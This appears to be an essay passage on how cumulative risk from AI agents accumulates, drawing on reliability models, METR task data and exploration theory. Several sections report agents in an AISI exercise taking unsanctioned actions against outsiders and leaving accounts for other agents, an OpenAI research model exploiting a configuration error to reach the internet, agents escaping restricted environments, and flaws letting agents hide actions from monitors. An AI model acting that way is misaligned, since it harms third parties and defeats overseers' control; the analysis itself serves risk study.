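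Ten runs in 122 is a rate of 8.2% per run. If this were the true rate and runs were independent, the chance of at least one such run in 50 would be 1 − (112/122)^50, or 98.6%. But the sample is small, and even if runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The chance for 50 runs would then be between 87% and 99.97%.

The average also combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had 9 such runs out of 43 (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 1 out of 35 (3%), and the other five models had none out of 44. For those five together, the rule of three still allows a rate as high as about 7%.

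The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions were part of a single line of activity by one agent. The 10 runs are therefore weaker evidence than 10 separate lapses would be, and the range of 4% to 15% is too narrow.

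None of these figures can serve as a hazard for ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left internet access open to see the most the models could do. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task, although agents misbehaved in some correctly prepared runs too. Customers can't buy the models in these configurations, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The count also measures attempts rather than harm, and the investigation found no real-world harm from them.

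### Does the hazard stay constant during a task?

A 500-step run may be more or less dangerous at step 400 than at step 4. The best data on this come from METR's tests of AI agents on software and research tasks, which METR ranks by how long a skilled human takes to complete them. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes the simplest explanation, that an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. This would happen if a task consisted of many small steps that all had to succeed. It would give the agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and doubling a task's length would square the agent's success rate. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

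The model also gives the task length for any required success rate. An agent that succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length should succeed on 80% of tasks about a third as long, 90% of tasks about a seventh as long, and 99% of tasks about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50% at 59 minutes, which implies 80% at 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close enough to fit the model, given the noise. The same 59-minute half-life implies 99% success only on tasks of about 50 seconds or less.

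Human performance did not fit so well. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. With a constant hazard, only 0.4% would have succeeded at 12 hours. (Ord's paper says 6.25%, because it halves the success rate each time the length doubles, where his own rule would square it.)

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the *Weibull* curve, which lets the hazard change with time. The chance of getting through a task of length t is

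e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

where λ sets the time scale and κ, the shape, determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is proportional to t^(κ−1). It is constant when κ is 1, rises when κ is above 1, as in a machine that wears out, and falls when κ is below 1. Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every model. The leading models lay between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans at about 0.37. At a shape of 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles, and at 0.37 by about a third.

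The next table compares three curves that all give a 50% success rate at the same task length.

| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% length | Constant hazard | Shape 0.6 | Shape 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.1% |
| 1/10 | 93.3% | 84.0% | 74.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 20.3% | 31.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6.3% | 19.7% |

Compared with a constant hazard and the same 50% length, a falling hazard makes an agent more reliable on long tasks but less reliable on short ones. With a shape parameter of 0.6, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about three seconds.

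In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that the hazard is constant. He was persuaded because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1, which means its hazard falls during a task. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He puts the shape parameter near 0.6 for most models, with little change over the years. Newer models improved because their hazard shrank by the same factor at every point in a task.

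The case for the Weibull curve over other curves with a falling hazard is weak. Hamilton compared it with the logistic curve that METR uses. Each curve fitted seven models better than the other did, and the logistic fitted slightly better overall. In March 2026, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results for that family from the remaining tasks. The Weibull curve did about as well as most of the alternatives.

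But curves that agree near 50% can differ greatly at high success rates. Ord notes that the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve. METR also found that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures affect the whole curve. If Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though it would have performed better.

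### What the task data can't settle

These results concern failed tasks, and most failed tasks harm nobody, for example when an agent gives up. An agent can also cause harm while doing well at its task, as AISI's agents did when they attacked outsiders to solve the exercise. An agent that gives up less easily would have a lower hazard of failure late in a task but might have a higher hazard of harm.

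The data also compare tasks of different lengths and don't record when during a run an agent went wrong. Hamilton warns that longer tasks also tend to be harder, so the curves can't separate the effect of time from that of difficulty.

Ord pointed out in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks can make the average hazard fall even if the hazard within each task never changes. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and the rest are hard, with a half-life of one hour. At the start, the average hazard is 38% per hour. After five hours, most of the remaining attempts are on easy tasks, and the average has dropped to about 10% per hour. An agent still working on a hard task faces the same hazard as it did at the start. Similarly, if an operator is unsure of the value of a fixed p, their estimate of it falls as more actions pass without harm.

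Even if the hazard falls during a task, an operator who keeps starting new tasks may gain little from it. For example, an agent might have a shape of 0.6 and a 1% chance of harm in a one-hour run. If the same curve holds for longer runs, a single 100-hour run has a 14.7% chance of harm, because the later hours are safer than the first. A hundred separate one-hour runs have a 63.4% chance of harm in total, because the hazard returns to its higher initial level at the start of each run.

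A falling Weibull hazard delays failure but still makes it certain in an endless run, because the cumulative hazard up to time t is (t/λ)^κ, which grows without limit for any κ above zero. The chance of failure reaches 95% at 4.3 times the 50% length with a constant hazard, about 11 times with a shape (κ) of 0.6, and about 52 times with the human shape of 0.37. The logistic curve used by METR also leads to certain failure, since its success rate tends to zero for very long tasks. In both cases, the certainty comes from the formula the analyst chose. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so the data can't show whether a real agent's success rate would level off above zero.

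### Hazards that rise

Some causes raise the hazard as a run continues. Butler and Finelli note that a design flaw may corrupt a program's internal state and so affect its later outputs. An AI agent has a similar weakness because it reads its own earlier work, so a mistake can become the premise for later steps. In his 2025 paper, Ord took the rough fit of a constant hazard as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

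Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of making an unnoticed error at each step, and its hazard of serious harm is 10^−6 per step before the first error and 10^−5 afterwards. Averaged over runs, the hazard is 10^−6 at the first step, 1.9 × 10^−6 at step 100 and 6.7 × 10^−6 at step 1,000. A tester who measured only first steps would expect a 0.1% chance of harm in a run of 1,000 steps, but the true figure is 0.43%. Butler and Finelli warn that a hazard that changes over time takes even more testing to measure than a constant one, because the tester has to measure it separately at each stage of a run.

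In AISI's exercise, the effect carried over between runs because the accounts and files one agent left behind were still there for the next. Restarting an agent clears its memory but doesn't undo its changes to the world.

Repairs can raise the hazard too. Most models of software reliability assume that fixing a fault removes it and does nothing else. Littlewood and Strigini object that a bad fix may add a new fault, with no limit on how much worse the system could become. Only another long period without failure would show that the fix was sound.

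The hazard can also rise when the system stays the same but its use changes. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. AI agents vary at least as much. METR reports that the length of task they can complete half the time is 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. If the hazard per minute is constant within each kind of work, moving an agent from software tasks to screen-based work would multiply its failure rate by 40 to 100.

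Attackers change the mix of queries on purpose. Suppose an ordinary query has a risk of 10^−9 and an attacker's query a risk of 10^−3. If one query in a million comes from an attacker, the average risk is 2 × 10^−9. If somebody then publishes the attack and the share of such queries rises to one in a thousand, the average risk becomes about 10^−6, roughly 500 times as high. The clean record from before the publication can't be used to estimate the new risk. The Alignment Research Center adds that attackers may spend more effort on the search than the developer's testers did.

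A test before release can't include queries that nobody has thought of yet. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure during deployment by tracking the highest elicitation probability among the queries users send. An operator could then see the risk rising before the first harm, if new attacks spread gradually and the first few attempts fail.

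## How fast the hazard must fall

A system can avoid harm forever only if the hazards of its actions have a finite sum. A hazard that falls towards zero may still fall too slowly for the sum to be finite.

Compare two systems whose hazards at action n are 1/(n + 1) and 1/(n + 1)². The first gets through N actions with probability 1/(N + 1), by the same cancelling product as in the earlier example of certain harm with no date. For the second, write k for n + 1. Each factor 1 − 1/k² equals (k − 1)(k + 1)/k², and nearly everything cancels when we multiply the factors from k = 2 to k = N + 1:

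S_N = (N + 2)/(2(N + 1))

This tends to 1/2 as N grows.

| Actions completed | Survival with hazard 1/(n + 1) | Survival with hazard 1/(n + 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 50.00005% |

Around the millionth action, the first hazard falls by about one part in a million per action, and the second by about two parts in a million. If the two systems keep improving at these rates, the first is certain to cause harm eventually, and the second has an even chance of never causing any.

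### The threshold at 1/n

Both systems have hazards close to c/n^a, where c sets the hazard's size and a sets how fast it falls. Comparing the sum of the hazards with the area under the curve c/x^a gives three cases for the cumulative hazard after N actions.

- If a is below 1, it grows like c × N^(1−a)/(1 − a), without limit.
- If a is exactly 1, it grows like c × ln N, also without limit but very slowly.
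- If a is above 1, it never exceeds c × a/(a − 1).

Survival forever is therefore possible only if a is above 1. As long as every hazard is below 1, the size of c doesn't change this, but it does affect how soon harm is likely. When a is 1, the survival probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/N^c.

Dividing the run into stages, each ten times as long as the one before, shows why the threshold lies at 1/n. If the hazard per action falls tenfold from one stage to the next, every stage adds the same amount to the cumulative hazard, and the total grows without limit. If it falls twentyfold, each stage adds half as much as the last, and the total is finite. To keep the total finite, experience must reduce the hazard per action proportionally faster than the number of actions grows.

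If the hazard falls only slightly faster than 1/n, as c/(n × (ln n)^b), the sum is finite only if b is above 1. (Substituting u = ln x turns the area under this curve into the area under c/u^b, so the threshold is the same as for hazards of c/n^b.) With b and c both equal to 1, survival falls roughly as 1/ln N, so it halves when the number of actions is squared, for example from a million to a trillion.

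If b is exactly 1, we can divide by a power of ln(ln n) and ask the same question again, and so on. No formula marks the exact boundary. If a list of hazards has an infinite sum, dividing each hazard by the running total so far gives a new list whose hazards shrink relative to the originals but still have an infinite sum.

### Certain harm that almost never arrives

If the hazard of the nth action is 0.001/n, harm is certain in an endless run, but the cumulative hazard after a billion actions is 0.021, so the chance of no harm by then is about 98%. A service that handled 1.1 trillion messages a year for 13.8 billion years, the age of the universe, would have about a 5% chance of harm. The chance would reach 50% after about 10^301 actions.

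A small change in *a* can change whether harm is certain over an endless run, but it barely affects the risk over a long finite run, as these figures for *c* = 0.001 show.

| Hazard at action n | Chance of harm in a billion actions | Chance of harm in an endless run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001/n^0.99 | 2.3% | 100% |
| 0.001/n | 2.1% | 100% |
| 0.001/n^1.01 | 1.9% | 9.6% |

In the last row, half of the total hazard comes after action 10^30. No test could tell these three systems apart, and operators would have no practical reason to try.

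### When use grows every year

Companies plan by the year, and the number of actions may grow from one year to the next. Suppose yearly volume grows by a factor g, while improvements change the hazard per action by a factor r, which is below 1 if the system is getting safer. Each year's cumulative hazard is then gr times the previous year's. If the first year's is H, the total over all years is

H + H(gr) + H(gr)² + … = H/(1 − gr)

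when gr is below 1, and infinite otherwise.

Suppose the number of actions triples every year and the first year's cumulative hazard is 1%. The next table compares a developer that halves the hazard per action every year with one that quarters it.

| Year | Hazard that year, if halved | Chance of harm so far, if halved | Hazard that year, if quartered | Chance of harm so far, if quartered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
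| 1 | 0.010 | 1.0% | 0.010 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.015 | 2.5% | 0.0075 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.051 | 12.4% | 0.0032 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.38 | 67.8% | 0.00075 | 3.7% |
| 15 | 2.9 | 99.98% | 0.00018 | 3.9% |

If the developer halves the hazard each year, each action is 512 times safer in year 10 than in year 1. But the developer takes almost 20,000 times as many actions, so the yearly risk is 38 times higher. If the developer quarters the hazard each year instead, gr is 0.75 and the total risk over all years is 0.01/0.25, or 4%.

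At r = 1/3, the yearly risk would stay at 1%, and the chance of harm would pass 50% after about 70 years. This case matches the 1/n threshold, with time counted in years instead of actions. If volume is multiplied by g each year and the hazard per action by r, the hazard falls roughly as 1/n^a, where a = ln(1/r)/ln g. When volume triples each year, halving the hazard each year gives a = 0.63, and quartering it gives a = 1.26.

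Real growth can be faster than in this example. Google's reported token volume doubled in about half a year. At that pace g is 4, and the risk per token would have to fall by more than three quarters every year. If growth stops, g is 1, and any steady yearly reduction is enough.

### Rival forecasts for software failures

Since the 1970s, software engineers have fitted *reliability-growth models* to data to describe how failures become rarer as programmers fix the faults behind them. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, treat failures as a Poisson process. If M(t) is the expected number of failures in the first t hours of running, the chance of no failure between times t and u is e^(−(M(u) − M(t))), so M(t) serves as the cumulative hazard. Failures may stop for good if M(t) levels off, but another failure is always certain to come if it grows without limit.

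The best-known models disagree about which of these happens.

| Model | Expected failures by time t | Failure rate at late times | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto | v × (1 − e^(−bt)) | falls exponentially | v |
| Musa–Okumoto | (1/θ) × ln(1 + λθt) | falls as 1/t | no limit |
| Duane and Crow | k × t^s, with s between 0 and 1 | falls as 1/t^(1−s) | no limit |

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about faults. Musa and Ackerman's "basic" model, which has the same form as Goel–Okumoto, assumes that all faults are equally likely to cause failures, so every repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount. The logarithmic Musa–Okumoto model assumes that some faults cause far more failures than others. Those faults tend to appear first, so each later repair lowers the failure rate by less.

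*Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth* (Miller, 1985) fits these models into one family. Miller gives each fault its own failure rate and assumes that programmers remove a fault the first time it causes a failure. For a broad choice of rates, the program's failure rate is proportional to 1/(t + β)^(α+1). The expected total number of failures is finite if α is above zero and infinite otherwise. Musa–Okumoto is the case α = 0, which puts it on the 1/n threshold. The Duane and Crow model has α below zero, and Goel–Okumoto is the limit as α and β grow together.

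One program's failure record may not be enough to tell which model is right. Miller proves that a large finite set of faults can produce almost the same failure times as an infinite set, and notes that engineers usually have only one record per program.

Musa and Ackerman work through a test with 98 failures in 11.03 hours of processor time. The basic model puts the eventual total at 105, with 95% confidence limits of 101 and 115, so about seven failures remain. A logarithmic curve that passes through the same 98 failures, with the same failure rate at the end of the test, predicts about 43 more failures by the time the test has run ten times as long, and another 43 for each tenfold increase after that.

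*Interval Approach to Testing Software* (1994) describes an experimental comparison of models by simplicity, predictive validity and other criteria. It reports that the two best were the basic and the logarithmic models, which give opposite answers about whether the sum is finite. Evidently a model can predict the next few failures well and still be wrong about the sum over an endless run.

The logarithmic model applies only while the expected number of failures is below the number of faults the program had at the start. Lecture slides from Colorado State University (2020) say this condition practically always holds, and they call it misleading to label the model as one with infinitely many faults. A fixed program has finitely many lines of code. If programmers remove each fault at its first failure and add no others, the number of failures can't exceed the number of faults.

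### A limit that needs no failure data

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derive an upper limit on the failure rate from the number of faults alone. A fault that causes failures at rate λ has a chance of e^(−λt) of remaining undiscovered after time t. Its average contribution to the failure rate is then λe^(−λt). Very active faults contribute little because programmers have probably removed them already, and very quiet ones because they hardly ever cause failures. The contribution is largest when λ is 1/t, where it equals 1/(et). With N faults, the failure rate after time t is therefore at most

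N/(et)

For 100 faults and 1,000 days of use, this is about one failure every 27 days. The calculation requires an estimate of N, but not of how active each fault is.

The upper limit on the hazard falls as 1/t, so its total over unlimited time is infinite. But N faults, each removed at its first failure, can cause at most N failures. The limit is calculated for the worst possible set of faults at each moment, and no single set is the worst at every moment. An infinite upper limit on the cumulative hazard therefore doesn't prove that harm is certain.

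Bishop and Bloomfield compared the theory with field data from Tropico-R, a telephone switching system. One generation of the system improved from about one failure a day to about one a year. The simple limit was sometimes too pessimistic by a factor of ten. A refined version, which also used the initial failure rate, came within a factor of three. Even after extensive use, the system sometimes failed more often than its trend suggested, apparently because new installations used the software in new ways.

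### Repairs after failures

In all these models, the hazard falls because faults are repaired, and most repairs follow a failure. Such repairs can reduce the risk of a terminal harm only if the same faults cause milder failures first.

Suppose that, in the program with 98 recorded failures, each failure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being terminal. If seven failures remain, the chance of a terminal one is about 0.7%, however long the program runs. If failures instead follow the logarithmic curve, the chance is 4.2% over the next tenfold increase in running time. Terminal harm is then certain in an endless run, but the chance reaches 50% only after about 16 tenfold increases.

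If a fault has no symptom milder than the harm itself, a repair that waits for symptoms comes too late. Inspections and deliberate attacks by testers can find such faults before they cause harm, but only if somebody thinks to look in the right place.

New releases are a second limit on repair. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) studied security flaws in OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its attention to security, and found strong statistical evidence of a decline over seven and a half years and 15 versions. But only 62% of the reported vulnerabilities were in the code when the study began. Later changes introduced the other 38%. The code added or altered in each version had up to 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines, or about one in 30,000 lines, and that density can only rise as more are reported.

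*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became more secure over time, but today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

These findings are compatible with old code that will cause only a finite number of further failures, while new code keeps adding more. Suppose each monthly release brings two new faults on average, and programmers remove every fault at its first failure. Once the original faults have gone, the failure rate approaches two a month and stays there, however many faults the programmers have fixed. For the total number of failures to be finite, the number of new faults per release would have to fall fast enough that its sum over all releases is finite.

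Occasional faulty repairs are less serious. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that a fault introduced at time s adds at most 1/(e(t − s)) to the failure rate at a later time t. Long after the repair, this is nearly the same as the limit for an original fault. But if programmers need to see d failures to identify each fault, the limit for the whole program is d times as high.

### A risk budget for all releases

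A company can also start from the total risk it will accept and divide it among its releases. Suppose it accepts a 1% chance of terminal harm over all the releases it will ever make, and allows release k at most 1%/(k(k + 1)). The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, because each 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and all terms but the first cancel. By the union bound, the chance that at least one release causes terminal harm is at most 1%, even if the releases share flaws.

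The next table compares this plan with one that halves the allowance at every release.

| Release | Allowance under 1%/(k(k + 1)) | Allowance if halved each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 102,400 |
| 20 | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 105 million |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10^32 |

Halving the allowed risk with each release soon requires a level of safety that no engineer could promise. The other plan lowers the limit more slowly, but any plan for endless releases must keep lowering it. A company that decides in advance when to stop could keep the limit constant. With 100 releases, it could allow each a risk of one in 10,000, which keeps the total risk below 1%.

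It is hard to show that a release meets its allowance. By the rule of three, the hundredth release under the gentler plan would need about 3 million clean trials, each covering as many actions as the release will take in its whole time in service. Without that evidence, the company has to rely on analysis, which can be wrong. If every release, whatever happened before it, has at least a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a terminal flaw that the analysis misses and that would cause the harm in service, the true risks add up without limit, even though the allowances on paper add up to 1%.

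### Voting on every step

Repeating a calculation and taking a vote can reduce errors much faster than 1/n. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

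They gave every move to a fresh run of a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, which saw only the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is correct with probability p, and all wrong votes agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

When p is 99.9%, each additional vote in the required lead makes an error about a thousand times less likely. With no voting, a run of this length would average about 1,050 errors. With a lead of two, the chance of no errors would be 35%, and with a lead of three, 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without an error.

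For a fixed chance of completing the whole task, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, and the total cost grows like s × ln s. In theory, the same method could make an endless run safe. To keep the risk at step n below 0.01/n², the lead would have to be 5 at the millionth step and 9 at the trillionth. The risks over all steps would then add up to less than 1.7%.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, and voting is less reliable when attempts share errors. In an early check on 10,000 moves, Meyerson and colleagues found that the model never got the same move wrong in both of two attempts. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, especially when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers. Discarding such answers reduced the overlap, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

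If the model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, requiring a larger lead in the vote makes that answer more likely to win. If this is true of one new question in a billion, the chance of an error at each step never drops much below one in a billion, no matter how many votes the operator collects. Meyerson and colleagues suggest varying the prompts or models, which might help.

The puzzle was also unusually well suited to this method, because every step had one correct answer and the model received the strategy in advance. The cost rises exponentially with the number of steps given to each agent, because two votes count as the same only if their whole sequences of moves match. It is unclear how many real tasks people can divide so finely. An agent deciding whether to delete a customer's files may have no single correct answer to vote for, and a majority vote for a harmful plan doesn't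 make the plan safe.

### Stopping the system

Repairs, budgets and votes reduce the hazard per action, but an operator can also stop the actions. If a system stops for good after N actions, its cumulative hazard is finite even if the hazard per action never falls. In the example with tripling volume and halved hazards, stopping after five years would leave the chance of harm at 12.4%.

A pause achieves less, as a recent case shows. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the second halt in three months. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause"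 again.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after tightening security and barring internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

If the hazard had been the same after the eleven-day pause as before, the pause would have postponed the risk and removed at most 3% of that year's, since eleven days are 3% of a year. Its value depends on the repairs made during it. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed. We can't tell from these fixes by what factor the hazard fell.

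METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

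Repeated pauses must meet the same condition as yearly improvement. If the number of actions triples between pauses, each pause must cut the hazard per action by more than two thirds for the total hazard to stay finite. A pause also stops only what the operator can switch off, so outsiders who have copies of a model can keep using it.

### The hazard that remains

If the hazard never drops below some fixed level above zero, harm is certain in an endless run, however fast the part above that level falls.

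The developer in the earlier example quarters its hazard per action each year while its volume triples, and its total risk over all years is 4%. If 1% of the original hazard per action comes from causes its improvements don't touch, such as stolen passwords or faulty disks, those causes add only 0.01% risk in the first year, but that risk triples every year along with the volume.

| Year | Chance of harm so far, no residual hazard | Chance of harm so far, with the residual hazard |
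|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| 8 | 3.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 95% |

For the first few years, the developer would see almost no difference between the two columns. If volume stayed at its first-year level, the residual hazard alone would take almost 7,000 years to reach a 50% chance of harm. Growth in use shortens this to less than a decade.

The cause of harm whose risk falls most slowly will therefore account for most of the risk in the end, even if it looked negligible at the start. In some systems, the design itself creates a residual hazard. For example, a learning agent that must keep trying unfamiliar actions to find out what they do will keep risking harm unless something limits how it explores.

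## Learning agents that must explore

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent takes an action at each step, receives an observation and a reward, and learns to choose actions that bring high rewards over time. It *exploits* when it takes the action that looks best so far, and *explores* when it takes another action to find out what happens. If some unfamiliar actions are dangerous, exploration is hazardous even when the agent works as its designers intended.

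Most theory avoids this problem by assuming *ergodicity*: the agent can get from any state of its environment to any other, so no mistake is final. The assumption helps theorists prove limits on *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. Without it, no agent can guarantee low regret in every environment. For example, an agent may have to choose between two identical doors, one leading to high rewards for ever and the other to none, with no way to come back and try again. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, warn that algorithms built for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in real ones, because the assumption rules out catastrophic failure.

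### Endless exploration means endless exposure

Suppose an agent has ten actions and picks one at random whenever it explores. One action is the best, another is deadly, and the agent starts out relying on one of the other eight. The next table shows the chance that it has picked the best action, if nothing stops it first. The chance is the same for the deadly action.

| Number of steps | Explores at step t with probability 1/t | Explores at step t with probability 1/t² |
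|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53.1% | 15.6% |
| 1 million | 76.5% | 15.7% |
| 1 trillion | 94.1% | 15.7% |
| Endless | 100% | 15.7% |

If the agent explores with probability 1/t² at step t, it explores only about 1.6 times on average in an endless run. It has an 84.3% chance of never picking the deadly action, and the same chance of never picking the best one. With probability 1/t, it explores infinitely often and is sure to pick the deadly action eventually. In half of all runs, it does so before it has tried the best action. No other rate would help, because the agent tries the best action infinitely often only if its exploration probabilities sum to infinity, and in that case it is also certain to try the deadly one.

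Even exploring with probability 1/t at step t can be too little for learning. If an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the chances of exploring at those steps add up to 1, so the agent almost surely explores it only finitely often. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) therefore introduces an agent called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. Inq's probability of exploring tends to zero, but its performance still approaches the best possible in every environment a program could simulate.

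### What the theorem assumes

The 2020 paper shows what follows from such a guarantee. An agent's *value* is its expected future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with earlier rewards weighted more heavily than later ones. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, its value with probability 1 approaches the best value available from its current position. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any precision.

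This goal is modest because it requires the agent to be optimal only "from its current position". An agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal, since no other behaviour would do better. Low regret is much harder to achieve, because regret is measured against the best the agent could have done from the beginning.

The theorem also requires the *No Heaven* assumption, that in the real environment no course of action brings the agent's value ever closer to 1. Under this assumption, the agent may receive the maximum reward at infinitely many separate steps, but it can't reach a state where its reward stays nearly maximal forever. An agent in such a state would have nothing to gain from exploring further.

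Finally, an event is *accessible infinitely often* if a situation that a program could recognise recurs infinitely often and, each time it does, following a certain plan for k steps would cause the event with probability at least ε. The plan must be one that a program could carry out, ε must be above zero, and the plan, k and ε must be the same each time. An event that is not accessible infinitely often *becomes inaccessible*.

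If a robot passes a cliff edge every day, and each time driving forward ten steps would have at least a 1% chance of sending it over, its destruction is accessible infinitely often. A perfect fence would make the fall inaccessible. So would a series of better and better fences that pushed the probability towards zero without reaching it, because the probability would eventually stay below any fixed positive threshold.

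### The agent tries everything

Under these assumptions, Cohen and colleagues prove their Try Everything Lemma. It covers any plan that a program could carry out, any recognisable situation that recurs infinitely often, and any number of steps m. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent almost surely follows the plan for m steps from that situation infinitely often.

The proof for a plan of one step goes as follows.

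1. Suppose there is a positive chance that the agent takes the planned action in this situation exactly three times and never again, although the situation keeps recurring.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent takes the action a fourth time, and then pays the maximum reward for ever. This environment is computable too, so the agent's value must approach the best available value there as well.
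3. An agent that never takes the action a fourth time has the same experience in both environments. By the No Heaven assumption, its value stays below 1 by some margin.
4. In the second environment, however, the best available value is 1 whenever the situation recurs, because a single action would start the endless reward. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption.

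The same argument works for any number in place of three, and it extends to longer plans one step at a time. If the agent completes the first m − 1 steps of an m-step plan infinitely often, it is infinitely often one action away from completing the plan, and the argument applies to that last action.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

Suppose the agent's destruction is accessible infinitely often. By the lemma, the agent follows the destructive plan infinitely often. Some of these attempts may overlap, but infinitely many do not. Each non-overlapping attempt multiplies the agent's chance of survival by at most 1 − ε, so that chance tends to zero, as it does whenever the risk per action has a fixed minimum above zero.

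If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and its environment has no heaven, any given event almost surely either happens or becomes inaccessible. This theorem applies whether the event is the agent's destruction, the loss of a hospital's records or something welcome, and it holds even if nobody has defined the event for the agent.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities to reach that state, since a person can do harm even with a pen. But the theorem doesn't establish any loss of ability. A chess program that can't destroy itself isn't incapacitated in the ordinary sense, and an agent would also satisfy the theorem if engineers blocked every fatal action. Cohen and colleagues compare blocking those actions to the way parents arrange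 a child's surroundings so that the child might break an arm while exploring, but not a neck.

*Weakly* asymptotically optimal agents have to approach the best value only on average over time, so they can neglect situations that become rare. With these agents, an event almost surely either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, meaning accessible at a share of steps that doesn't shrink to zero. If a robot passed the cliff edge only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it could go forever without falling, and this weaker theorem would still hold.

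### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem doesn't establish when harm will occur, because the lemma puts no limit on the time between tries. For example, an agent that took a 1% risk of destruction at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would have an 88.6% chance of surviving a trillion steps.

The proof also depends on requiring the agent to perform well in every computable environment, including bizarre ones in which the fourth leap off a cliff brings endless reward. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep testing such ideas. A designer can remove the need for these tests by ruling out such environments in advance, where that is possible, or by accepting poor performance in them.

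Cohen and colleagues claim more than they prove when they write that their results apply to any agent that can't exclude any computable environment in advance. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gives every computable environment some probability and maximizes its expected reward. It excludes none of these environments, but it isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. They show how a simpler agent of the same kind can stop exploring.

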